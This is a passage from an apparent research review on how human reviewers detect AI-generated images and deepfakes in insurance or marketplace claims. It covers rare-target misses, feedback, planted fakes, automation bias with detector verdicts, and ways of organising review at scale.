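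A newer explanation is that people get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. Targets appeared in half the displays for some participants and in a tenth for the others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether participants had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in several analyses their minds wandered more when targets were rare. In most analyses, the rarity of targets explained little more about the misses once the researchers accounted for mind wandering.

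Dewis and colleagues allow that rarity may cause errors directly as well as through mind wandering, because some of their models fitted almost equally well with a direct effect included. They also assigned people to rare or common targets at random, but could not do the same for mind wandering. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a stricter criterion for reporting a target reduces false alarms but increases misses, whereas people whose minds had wandered made more of both errors. A reviewer whose mind wanders may therefore accuse more honest customers as well as accept more fakes.

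A rare kind of target can be easy to miss even when targets in general are fairly common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Of the 78 illegal items in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found only 27 per cent of these, compared with 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. By analogy, reviewers who often see fake receipts might still miss the occasional fake X-ray.

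Rarity does not increase misses in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy. The best current fakes are not easy to spot, so this result gives little reassurance about catching them when they are rare.

### Deepfakes under realistic viewing conditions

The most direct evidence on synthetic media comes from videos. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva divided 913 people among ten versions of a test, five of which used ordinary deepfakes. In the basic version, people watched silent 12-second clips of faces, half of them fake. They had no time limit and learned after each answer whether they were right. The researchers had removed fakes that had glaring faults or looked identical to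 the original. Each of the other versions changed one condition.

| Viewing condition | Fakes caught | What changed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 73.3% | – |
| Only 20% of clips fake | 54.8% | Criterion |
| Clips cut to two seconds | 65.3% | d′ and criterion |
| Heavily compressed video | 65.5% | d′ |
| Counting digits while watching | 67.4% | d′ |

Rarity reduced the hit rate most. In the basic version, d′ was 1.29, the criterion was almost exactly neutral and people wrongly flagged 28.1 per cent of real videos. When fakes were rare, d′ did not change significantly. If it stayed at 1.29, the share of real videos wrongly flagged must have fallen to about 13 per cent.

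Unlike a strict criterion, haste, distraction and poor picture quality made real and fake videos harder to tell apart. Compression had by far the largest effect on d′, about 1.4 standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 each for short clips and distraction. A manager can offset a strict criterion by encouraging reviewers to flag more images, but this cannot restore details lost to compression.

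Josephs and colleagues tested these conditions separately, while a reviewer on a busy marketplace may face all four at once. They suggest that the effects may add up. Fakes are also probably far rarer in most claims queues than the 20 per cent used in the study, so the criterion might shift further there. On the other hand, the participants received feedback after every clip, which tends to strengthen the low-prevalence effect. The clips also showed moving faces, which offer different clues from a photograph of a torn coat.

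Combining answers protected accuracy under some conditions. In the basic version, the majority verdict was right on 84 per cent of videos. Its accuracy remained at 80 to 82 per cent with distraction, short clips or rare fakes, but fell to 72 per cent with compression. The result for rare fakes is weaker than it looks, because calling every video real would score 80 per cent when four in five are real.

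### Long shifts and short deadlines

The size of a queue limits how long anyone can spend on each picture. At 27 seconds per image, the average pace of the intelligence analysts described earlier, 10,000 images would take 75 hours. At the 7.3 seconds that Pavão's users averaged, they would take about 20 hours. A quota that allows less time will reduce accuracy, though perhaps not by much for whole images seen at a glance. The Northwestern participants lost only about five percentage points of accuracy when they had one second instead of five. In the deepfake study, a two-second limit reduced the hit rate by eight percentage points, even though a typical answer had taken only 2.8 seconds without a limit.

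Kosovicheva and colleagues summarise research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for infrequent events, which reviewers need during long shifts. People do worse when the events are rarer. Their performance also declines over time, which at least one review attributes to a change in how readily they report an event, not to a reduced ability to tell events from non-events. Varied targets can slow the decline, while mentally demanding tasks can speed it up. A marketplace queue is both varied and demanding, so these findings do not predict how quickly its reviewers' performance would decline.

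Vigilance experiments also differ from image review in how long the signal lasts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that participants in those experiments watched for brief signals that disappeared, whereas a screening image stays visible until the reader moves on. A reviewer whose attention lapses can look again, unless a quota discourages it.

None of the laboratory experiments lasted a full working day. The deepfake test took a median of about 15 minutes and the road-hazard sessions took about 30. Only the mammography study observed people over months of ordinary work, and its radiologists were looking for tumours. Content moderators may also have to view violent or abusive material between routine pictures, which could plausibly wear down their attention, but these experiments did not include such material. Claims about fatigue in people who review synthetic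 images are therefore extrapolated from other tasks.

### Do warnings and feedback help?

To counter the low-prevalence effect, a company might tell reviewers about it and about their own mistakes. The road-hazard study tested both measures. In one experiment, half of the 32 drivers read a warning that people often miss rare events, with advice to look for them carefully. The warning made no significant difference. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the warning clearly did not remove the effect.

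Reviewers probably need to be told that fakes exist. Most of the radiologists in Tordjman's study did not mention AI-generated images until the researchers revealed that there were some. But a general instruction may not have the same influence as experience. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations affect search differently depending on whether people learned them from the task or from instructions.

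Feedback can produce the low-prevalence effect instead of curing it. Kosovicheva's team ran versions of the experiment with different kinds of feedback, each with 16 new drivers:

| Feedback | Misses, 50% hazards | Misses, 4% hazards | Criterion, 50% → 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 → 0.99 |
| Only after a miss | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 → 0.52 |
| None after individual clips | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 → 0.46 |

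Without feedback on individual clips, drivers missed rare and common hazards at about the same rate. Accurate feedback seems to teach people how rare the targets are, and they adjust their criterion accordingly.

An experiment on skin lesions found the same pattern in a task closer to checking submitted photographs, because people judged one still image at a time. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected more than 300,000 answers from 803 users of a medical image app, including students, nurses and doctors, who judged whether each lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. With feedback, people used a stricter criterion for calling a lesion a melanoma when 20 per cent of the lesions were melanomas than when 50 per cent were. Without feedback, the criterion hardly changed. Caruso and colleagues cite a similar result for people comparing unfamiliar faces, as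 passport officers do, in which rare mismatches produced the effect only with feedback.

However, withholding feedback does not reliably solve the problem. The participants in the mind-wandering study received none and still missed more targets when targets were rare. They had to search each display, so early stopping and boredom could have increased their misses even if their criterion did not shift. People without feedback can also become more likely to report a target as targets become rare. Wolfe describes an earlier experiment in which people became more willing to call ambiguous dots blue when blue dots became rare. A reviewer who never learns how cases turned out might similarly start to judge ordinary photographs fake, and would have no chance to learn what new generators' images look like.

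In a real queue, reviewers are likely to hear more about the genuine images they reject than the fakes they accept, because an honest customer whose claim is refused will often complain, while a fraudster who has been paid will not. This probably pushes reviewers towards accepting images. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers learn in a similar way from the times they brake unnecessarily.

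Feedback only about misses should have the opposite effect. Drivers who received it missed 25.6 per cent of rare hazards, while those who received full feedback missed 39.7 per cent. Their average d′ and criterion imply a false alarm rate of about 4 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for the full-feedback group. An insurer can give this feedback only on fakes it knows about, and the easiest way to have some is to plant them.

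### What do planted fakes achieve?

Airports already use software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into the X-rays of real luggage, then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require this system, mainly to train screeners and monitor them individually. Airports that adopted it had higher detection rates than airports that had not, though other differences between the airports might explain that. The performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot check which settings work best.

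In one experiment, Becker's team tested the principle by asking 81 students to look for a T or an O, each present in 10 per cent of the ordinary displays. Adding planted targets raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent, while false alarms stayed below 2 per cent. Planting helped whether or not students received feedback on the planted targets, although those who received it did better overall. Becker's team concludes that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common.

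The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Hits rose by 8.4 percentage points for the letter that made up 80 per cent of the planted targets and by 3.0 points for the other letter, though the smaller rise could be chance. In another experiment, there was no benefit for a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes similar to the letter they had met most often, which may explain the difference. If the same holds for photographs, planting fake receipts from one generator may do little to help reviewers notice fake car damage from another.

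These experiments used many planted targets. In the one with 81 students, planted targets made up a quarter of all displays, so people had a third more displays to examine. Evans and colleagues planted only 50 cancers in nine months, and radiologists missed 30 per cent of them. Planting a few cases can measure reviewers' performance without improving it, but even a reliable measurement needs a fair number. If a reviewer catches 70 per cent of 50 planted fakes, the true hit rate could be about 13 percentage points higher or lower.

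False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem with photographs than with letters, because real and synthetic receipts are much easier to confuse than a T and an L viewed directly. In the skin-lesion study, people who received feedback on a batch of images that was half melanomas were more willing to answer "melanoma" in the next batch. In most conditions this raised false alarms as well as hits, while d′ changed little or not at all. The change in criterion lasted through the next 80 images, and a longer delay between batches did not significantly weaken it.

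The deepfake study allows a rough estimate of what would happen if a burst of frequent fakes moved its viewers from the criterion they used when fakes were rare back to a neutral one. Among 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, they would catch about 18 more fakes and wrongly flag about 1,500 more real videos. That might be acceptable if a flag leads to a quick second look, but not if it delays an honest person's payment for weeks.

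Planted claims must also have a believable customer history and description, or reviewers will learn to recognise the planted claims rather than the fake images. The company must remove these claims before anyone pays, refuses or reports them.

### Breaks, batches and other remedies

Breaks and small batches do not prevent the criterion from shifting. Kosovicheva's drivers could rest every 60 clips, and the batches in the skin-lesion study had only 80 images, yet both studies found the low-prevalence effect. Shorter sessions might still reduce mind wandering, but Dewis and colleagues did not test that.

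Rotating reviewers between queues could help or harm, depending on where they have been working. The skin-lesion results suggest that someone who has just worked on a queue with many confirmed fakes would be more likely to call images fake in the next queue. A reviewer who has just cleared hundreds of photographs and learned that they were genuine would be less likely to do so.

Other remedies have had limited or mixed results. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which people had to wait before answering, saw half of each display at a time, or learned which parts they had not yet looked at. None removed the effect. Filming people as they searched improved detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets. Having two people check each image reduced the effect in one study but not in another. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did not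 improve detection beyond what two readers achieved, so a company that can afford only one of the two has no clear reason to prefer planted cases.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but that prevalence affected performance more than reward did. A bonus for every fake caught would encourage reviewers to accuse honest claimants unless the company deducted money for false alarms.

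Exaggerated feedback can even reverse the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram-reading experiment in which feedback overstated how many cancers people had missed, and they became too ready to report cancer. An employer that used this method would have to mislead its staff, and the false alarms would harm its customers.

One change of task did eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. They often picked the actual target, however rare targets were. A platform could similarly ask reviewers to choose the most suspicious photograph in each batch of 20. But at 1 per cent prevalence, only about 18 per cent of batches would contain a fake, so more than four in five chosen photographs would be genuine, and someone would still have to decide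 whether each one was fake. When other researchers added that second decision to the letter task, the effect returned.

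## What happens when reviewers see the detector's verdict?

Reviewers who see a detector's score or flag beside each image can go wrong in two ways. They may follow a wrong flag despite contrary evidence, which is called automation bias, or stop looking carefully because no flag appeared, which is usually called complacency. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which the two had separate causes. False alarms affected how readily people acted on an alarm but not how far they trusted the absence of one, and misses did the opposite. Since reviewers seldom learn of misses, they may go on trusting the absence of a flag for longer than they should.

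Which error matters more depends on how often the detector flags images. Suppose a queue of 10,000 images contains 100 fakes, and the detector performs as Gemini-3-Flash did on dispute photographs, catching 58 per cent of fakes with no false alarms. Reviewers can safely follow every flag, but the 42 missed fakes are among the 9,942 images without a flag, where only an attentive reviewer could find them. With claude-fable-5's error rates on the portraits that Kim and colleagues used, an image without a flag is almost certainly real, but about 2,250 of roughly 2,350 flags are wrong.

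Reviewers can reasonably relax a little when the detector that flags less often does not flag an image, because the chance that the image is fake has fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. How much is lost depends on what the reviewer would otherwise have caught. An average participant in the dispute study would have added far more false alarms than correct flags, so little is lost if that person stops trying. Complacency does more harm in a reviewer who can compare two videos of the same crabs or see the claimant's history, because that reviewer has more to contribute.

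### Does the absence of a flag make an image more believable?

When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) calls this the implied truth effect and notes that it persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of AI labels in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They asked 1,354 people whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a false claim. One group saw no labels and another saw correct "AI-Generated" labels. In a third group, one in three posts was wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled.

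The labels helped people reject false claims with AI-generated pictures, but only slightly, raising the rate from 82.1 to 84.9 per cent. People who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures and to disbelieve true claims with AI-generated ones. Their ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from a d′ of 0.47 to 0.41. Similarly, a claimant who submits a genuine photograph of somebody else's broken windscreen could benefit if the reviewer takes the absence of an AI flag as support for the claim.

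Zhou and colleagues told 390 Americans that two detectors would help them sort real faces from synthetic ones. There were no detectors, and the verdicts shown were right for exactly half the real faces and half the synthetic ones, so they carried no information. Averaged over the conditions, people still answered "real" for about 71 per cent of the faces marked real and 42 per cent of those marked synthetic.

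People agreed with "real" verdicts 67 to 74 per cent of the time and with "synthetic" verdicts 53 to 63 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues link this gap to the implied truth effect. But people answered "real" for about 56 per cent of all faces, so the gap could also reflect a general lean towards that answer. The study had no comparison group that judged the faces without verdicts.

The researchers also told participants that one detector wrongly flagged 3 per cent of real images and the other 30 per cent. In one group, people agreed more often with "real" verdicts from the second detector (74 against 67 per cent), presumably because they thought a detector that flags so much would miss few fakes. A second group, which had first read about crimes committed with deepfakes, showed no significant difference. It is also unsafe to assume that a detector with many false alarms misses few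 fakes. The better video detector in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study flagged most real videos, yet it failed to flag a slightly larger share of fakes than of real videos.

### A deepfake experiment from 2020

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on showing people a detector's prediction. The detector had beaten 2,115 others in a public contest for deepfake detectors. The main test used 50 ten-second videos of unknown actors, and participants knew that half were deepfakes. The researchers recruited 304 paid participants, and another 9,188 people found the experiment's website themselves.

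Each person watched a video and moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was real or fake. They then saw the model's estimated probability that it was fake and could move the slider again. The paid participants were right 66 per cent of the time before seeing the estimate and 73 per cent afterwards. The model alone was right on 80 per cent of the videos. It caught 84 per cent of the deepfakes, compared with 57 per cent for people alone. The model and people alone each correctly identified about three-quarters of the real videos.

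People mostly kept their first answer after seeing the model's prediction, moving the slider in 24 per cent of trials and changing their verdict in 12 per cent. The prediction made them 10.4 per cent more accurate on average on the 40 videos that the model classified correctly, and 2.7 per cent less accurate on the ten where it was wrong or undecided.

On some videos, the loss was larger than this small average. The model gave one very blurry deepfake a 28 per cent chance of being fake, and people became 18 per cent less accurate on it. It gave a deepfake of Kim Jong-un a 2 per cent chance, and the share of people who recognised the fake fell from 56 to 34 per cent after they saw that estimate. For a deepfake of Vladimir Putin, the model's estimate was 8 per cent, and the share fell from 70 to 55 per cent. The model may have failed on these two videos because they had altered lip movements,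 while it had been trained on swapped faces.

According to the paper's abstract, people who could see the model's prediction were more accurate than either people or the model alone. This is true when many people's answers to each video are averaged, and that average outperformed the model at every threshold. The typical individual was still seven points below the model, and a claims department usually gets only one reviewer's answer.

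The videos and the model are now dated. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2024 reanalysis, found that the prediction did not help more partly because people who saw it still made poor use of clues such as a flickering face. Some later experiments also used older fakes. Zhou and colleagues, for example, collected answers in 2024 about faces from a collection published in 2022. *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) gave AI advice on deepfake faces to 381 UK residents, who accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice too often.

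### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

Groh and colleagues' result for individuals fits a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

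This finding compares the combination only with the better of the human and the AI working alone. Martech Zone, a marketing site, misstates it by reporting that the combination does worse "than either working alone", which would mean that AI makes people worse. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, people did better after seeing the AI's prediction, but they would have done better still by copying it.

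The result depends on whether the reviewer or the detector is better alone. MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers work, reports that combining people and AI is most likely to succeed on tasks where people outperform AI alone. Where AI is better, giving people the final decision tends to lower accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, on which AI alone was 73 per cent accurate.

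Whether people or automated tools are better at judging synthetic evidence depends on the material. People were far better than detectors on Postiglione and colleagues' home videos, while multimodal models had a much higher d′ than people on dispute photographs. A company therefore has to test both its reviewers and its detector on its own images to know whether having a person make the final decision is likely to help. The experiments in the meta-analysis also gave people and AI the same task, whereas a claims handler may have evidence that the detector never receives.

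### Does expertise protect against a wrong verdict?

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten AI ratings were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

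*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller study in which nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks pointed to aneurysms that were not there.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Scans rated clear: without AI → with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
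| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63% → 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60% → 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63% → 63% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The falls in that column overstate the harm because they combine the benefit of right advice with the damage from wrong advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study could not separate the two. The simulated product was also wrong on 30 per cent of the later mammograms. The aneurysm study compared readings with and without AI, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

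These experienced readers were doing a job they knew well, but spotting synthetic X-rays is a different job. The senior radiologists in Tordjman's study did no better at it than their juniors. If a detector wrongly passes a fake X-ray, it may reassure a senior radiologist as easily as a beginner, although neither study tested this.

### When should the verdict appear?

Asking reviewers to judge an image before they see the detector's verdict should protect their own opinion. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this on a passport officer's task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The software was right on 92.5 per cent of pairs.

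In one experiment, 86 people judged some pairs without advice, some with the software's verdict on screen from the start, and some by answering first and seeing the verdict only if it contradicted them. Both kinds of advice improved accuracy, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. People were right 93.2 per cent of the time when they answered first, and the paper's breakdown of errors implies 92.3 per cent when they saw the verdict immediately.

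When the verdict was visible from the start, people followed wrong advice in 2.1 per cent of all decisions. When they judged first, they switched to a wrong verdict in only 0.9 per cent, but in another 1.9 per cent they had already made the same mistake as the software, so no warning appeared. A company that shows verdicts only after a disagreement will also give reviewers no warning when they make the same mistake as the detector, and people and models often miss the same fakes among dispute photographs.

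In another experiment, letting people request the verdict did not improve overall accuracy either. The 80 participants requested it on 26.5 per cent of pairs. They followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, but did worse on pairs where they had not asked and the software would have been right. This arrangement depends on reviewers knowing when they need help. People who reported more confidence after Kim and colleagues' portrait test had scored somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.38), but that is weak evidence that a person can tell which images they got wrong.

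### Label, number, marked region or explanation?

There is modest evidence that showing people a detector's verdict makes them more accurate. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2023), Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues asked people to judge 18 faces alone and 18 with help from a detector. Some saw its verdict, some saw a heatmap of the regions that most influenced it, and some saw both. Accuracy was about 56 per cent without help and 59 per cent with the verdict, or 61 per cent with the better of two kinds of detector. The heatmap did not significantly improve accuracy, alone or with the verdict. People who saw both agreed with the detector more often than those who saw only the verdict, so the heatmap seems to have made the verdict more persuasive without making people more accurate.

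The detectors in that test were right only 50 to 60 per cent of the time, so following them could help little. The researchers therefore replaced them with invented verdicts that were 90 per cent accurate. People's accuracy rose only to 63 per cent, or 65 per cent when a message truthfully stated the verdicts' accuracy. Copying every verdict would have scored 90 per cent. People rejected a great deal of good advice, so automation bias was not the main problem here.

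There is less evidence that adding a number to the label helps. Kokje and colleagues showed some participants a similarity score as well as the software's verdict, and explained that a score above 60 per cent counted as a match. Participants did worse on pairs for which they had requested the score. They probably requested it when they already doubted the verdict, so the score may not have caused the mistakes, but it did not resolve their doubts.

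Confidence can also backfire when the verdict is an accusation. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people read statements beside an invented AI verdict, shown on a slider from −50 to +50. According to the title, they wrongly rejected confident verdicts that a statement was a lie. Judging statements differs from judging images, and none of these experiments directly compared a label with a probability for synthetic images.

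A company would also have to adjust the detector's probability for how rare fakes are before showing it to reviewers, who would otherwise read an inflated 99 per cent as near-certainty.

Explanations have produced mixed results. In the 2026 UK experiment, visual explanations made people more accurate and more trusting, but no better at telling when to follow the AI. Developers often use easier measures, such as users' confidence. *LayLens* (2025) presents a tool that explains deepfake images in simple language and shows a plausible reconstruction of the original. Its 15 test users examined only manipulated images, and 80 per cent said the experience had made them more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. The test did not measure whether their detection had improved, and greater confidence without greater skill would be harmful.

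The effort needed to disagree also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports, and they were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra work. If an insurer requires a written justification for overriding a detector but only one click for agreeing with it, it should expect reviewers to leave more of the detector's errors uncorrected.

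### What does an independent opinion cost?

Reviewers can also lose their independence by seeing another person's verdict. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that the two readers agreed more often when the more experienced one went first, which suggests that the second reading was not fully independent. However, the study found no harm to the service's results.

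Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared showing people an AI's advice with keeping the human and AI judgements separate. In the separate procedure, a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers applied this rule to ten existing collections of human and AI judgements, including Groh and colleagues' deepfake videos. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

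The difference arose when the person and the AI disagreed, which happened in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, while an independent second person chose the AI's answer 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. On these figures, the independent procedure is better if the AI is right in at least about half of the disagreements.

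Part of the advantage may come from using two people, since the procedure was compared with showing advice to only one. The procedure also depends on people having some ability at the task. It did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people judged correctly only 51 per cent of the time without advice.

The second person was needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. Groh and colleagues' participants took a median of 22 seconds to judge a video and 3 seconds to reconsider after seeing the prediction. At that pace, 10,000 items would take about 69 hours if reviewers judged first and then saw the score, and 75 to 91 hours with independent judgements. Showing the score from the start might be faster than either, but much of the time saved would probably come from reviewers looking less carefully.

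When fakes are rare, the extra false alarms may be a bigger problem than the extra hours. Suppose a company used this procedure with Gemini-3-Flash and two average participants from the dispute study, and all their errors were independent. The hit rate would rise from the model's 58 per cent to about 69 per cent, but the two people would wrongly outvote the model on about 13 per cent of real photographs. Among 10,000 images with 100 fakes, the procedure would catch 11 more fakes but flag nearly 1,300 honest claimants.

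## How should review be organised at platform scale?

Suppose a marketplace receives 100,000 claim photographs a day, of which 1,000 are synthetic. Its detector catches 72 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real photographs, the rates Biometric Update reported for a leading detector of morphed passport photos. Its reviewers catch 75 per cent of fakes and wrongly flag 25 per cent of real photographs, about as well as the public did on Northwestern University's website. The marketplace could divide the work in four ways.

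If people screen everything, they catch 750 fakes and wrongly flag 24,750 real photographs. At 27 seconds per image, the intelligence analysts' pace, this takes 750 hours a day, or a hundred people working seven and a half hours without a break. The error rates would also change, because people who rarely see a fake start to lean towards answering "real". Larger platforms could not review everything this way. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. Each reviewer would have had to check 4 million posts a month.

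If the detector screens first, it flags 720 fakes and 990 real photographs, and people check only those 1,710 images. If their errors are unrelated to the detector's, they confirm the flag on 540 of the fakes and 248 of the real photographs. The work takes 13 hours at the same pace, so the marketplace could allow several minutes per image. Fakes make up 42 per cent of the flagged images, so reviewers also have much less reason to favour "real". The drawback is that no reviewer sees the 280 fakes that the detector missed.

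A third option is the independent procedure from the previous section, in which a second person settles any disagreement between the first person and the detector. This catches about 833 fakes but wrongly flags about 6,560 real photographs, and it requires about 125,600 human judgements. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure on six collections of human and AI judgements. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions. But the AI alone was more accurate in all six. The procedure therefore makes most sense for an organisation that already pays several people to examine each case, as many breast-screening programmes do.

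The fourth arrangement is risk-based selection with random audits. The marketplace uses what it knows about a claim, such as its value and the age of the account, to choose the detector's threshold. Suppose the 10,000 riskiest claims contain half the fakes. The marketplace lowers the threshold for these until the detector flags 5 per cent of real photographs, and raises it for the other 90,000 until the detector flags 0.3 per cent. In the bell-curve model, the detector then flags about 730 fakes, slightly more than with a single threshold, and 744 real photographs, a quarter fewer. Staff also check a random sample of the claims the detector passed.

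| Arrangement | Fakes caught, of 1,000 | Real images called fake, of 99,000 | Images people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screen everything | 750 | 24,750 | 100,000 |
| Detector first, then a person | 540 | 248 | 1,710 |
| Person and detector separately, second person settles | 833 | 6,559 | 125,635 |
| Risk-based thresholds, then a person, with 350 audits | 548 | 186 | 1,824 |

### What does a second look add?

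In the detector-first arrangement, the second judge raises the share of flags that are correct from 42 to 69 per cent. The marketplace could get almost the same result without any reviewers by raising the detector's threshold until it flagged only 0.25 per cent of real photographs. With the detector's d′ at about 2.9, the bell-curve model predicts that it would then flag 541 fakes and 248 real photographs.

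Real scores may not follow the model, and some organisations need a person to decide regardless of these results. The EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), from a European border-security project, notes that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of biometric identification systems used in border management. Still, the comparison suggests that a moderately able person looking at the same picture adds little. Follow-up is more useful when it provides evidence the detector didn't have. Suppose the marketplace asks everyone it flags for a new photograph through a secure app, and this exposes 95 per cent of the fraudsters and wrongly fails 2 per cent of the honest customers. With these invented rates, 684 fakes and only 20 real photographs would still be flagged. Raising the detector's threshold until it gave only 20 false alarms would make it miss about three-quarters of the fakes.

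The next table repeats the example with one fake in a thousand images and with correlated errors. The correlation between the two judges' errors is 0.3 on fakes, similar to what Tan and colleagues measured between people and models. The correlation of 0.1 on real photographs is a guess.

| Stage | Fakes / real at 1% prevalence | Precision | Fakes / real at 0.1% prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
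| Detector's flags | 720 / 990 | 42% | 72 / 999 | 7% |
| Confirmed by a person, unrelated errors | 540 / 248 | 69% | 54 / 250 | 18% |
| Confirmed by a person, related errors | 598 / 674 | 47% | 60 / 680 | 8% |
| Confirmed by new evidence | 684 / 20 | 97% | 68 / 20 | 77% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the detector's and the reviewer's mistakes on real photographs raises the share of false flags the reviewer confirms from 25 to 68 per cent, because the detector wrongly flags so few of these photographs. At a correlation of 0.17, the reviewer would confirm every false flag. Their mistakes could easily be correlated, since an over-processed phone picture may look wrong to both, and a reviewer who has seen the flag is more likely to agree with it.

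Adding more people to each review has limits too. Rathgeb, Nichols and colleagues (2022), in *Crowd-powered Face Manipulation Detection*, combined the answers of up to seven people on manipulated faces and found that the group was highly accurate, though individuals were only moderately accurate. Giving more weight to confident answers worked best. Seven people could reasonably judge a few hundred disputed images a day, but not 100,000.

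### NIST's advice to passport offices

The most detailed official guidance on organising this kind of work is Ngan and Grother's 2025 report on morphed passport photos. They recommend matching the threshold to the number of flags staff can investigate, and lowering it where the risk is higher. If the marketplace could investigate only 800 cases a day, for instance, it would have to raise the threshold to roughly the point where the detector flags 541 fakes and 248 real photographs.

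A lower threshold requires more staff to handle the extra flags. In remote enrolment, where an applicant might hold a printed morph up to the camera, it also requires staffed offices that flagged applicants can reach. A higher threshold suits an airport gate, since nearly all travellers are using their own passports. The airport might even skip morph detection for passports from countries that photograph every applicant in person.

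After a photo is flagged, the investigator looks for visible traces of blending and then checks the file's metadata, which may include the name of the morphing program unless the forger edited it. For a renewal, the investigator retrieves all earlier photos of the applicant and compares them with the new one, by eye and with software. Searching the whole database can also help. If someone applies for a first passport and the search returns a different person with a high but slightly reduced similarity score, the photo may have that person's face blended into it.

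None of these checks is conclusive on its own. Ageing, surgery and poor picture quality also reduce similarity scores, and a scar may be missing from the older photo because the injury came later. If suspicion remains, Ngan and Grother recommend that the agency reject the application, keep the documents and ask for a new trusted photo, taken at an official site if possible. They acknowledge that this can be costly and inconvenient.

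They also suggest combining several checks and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence. This is sound as long as the agency accounts for overlap between the checks. Face matching and two-photo morph detection both rely on face recognition, so an old or blurry reference picture could cause errors in both.

A marketplace can copy most of this procedure. It can use the seller's packing footage and the customer's earlier claims as prior photos, a duplicate search instead of the face database, and a picture taken in its own app instead of the trusted photo.

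### Which images are worth a reviewer's time?

The simplest way to share work is to give people the images the detector is least certain about. This can waste their time, because an image may be too blurred for anyone to judge. "Learning to defer" methods therefore also estimate how likely the person is to be right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) summarises the basic version, in which the system passes a case to a person whenever the person is at least as likely as the software to get it right.

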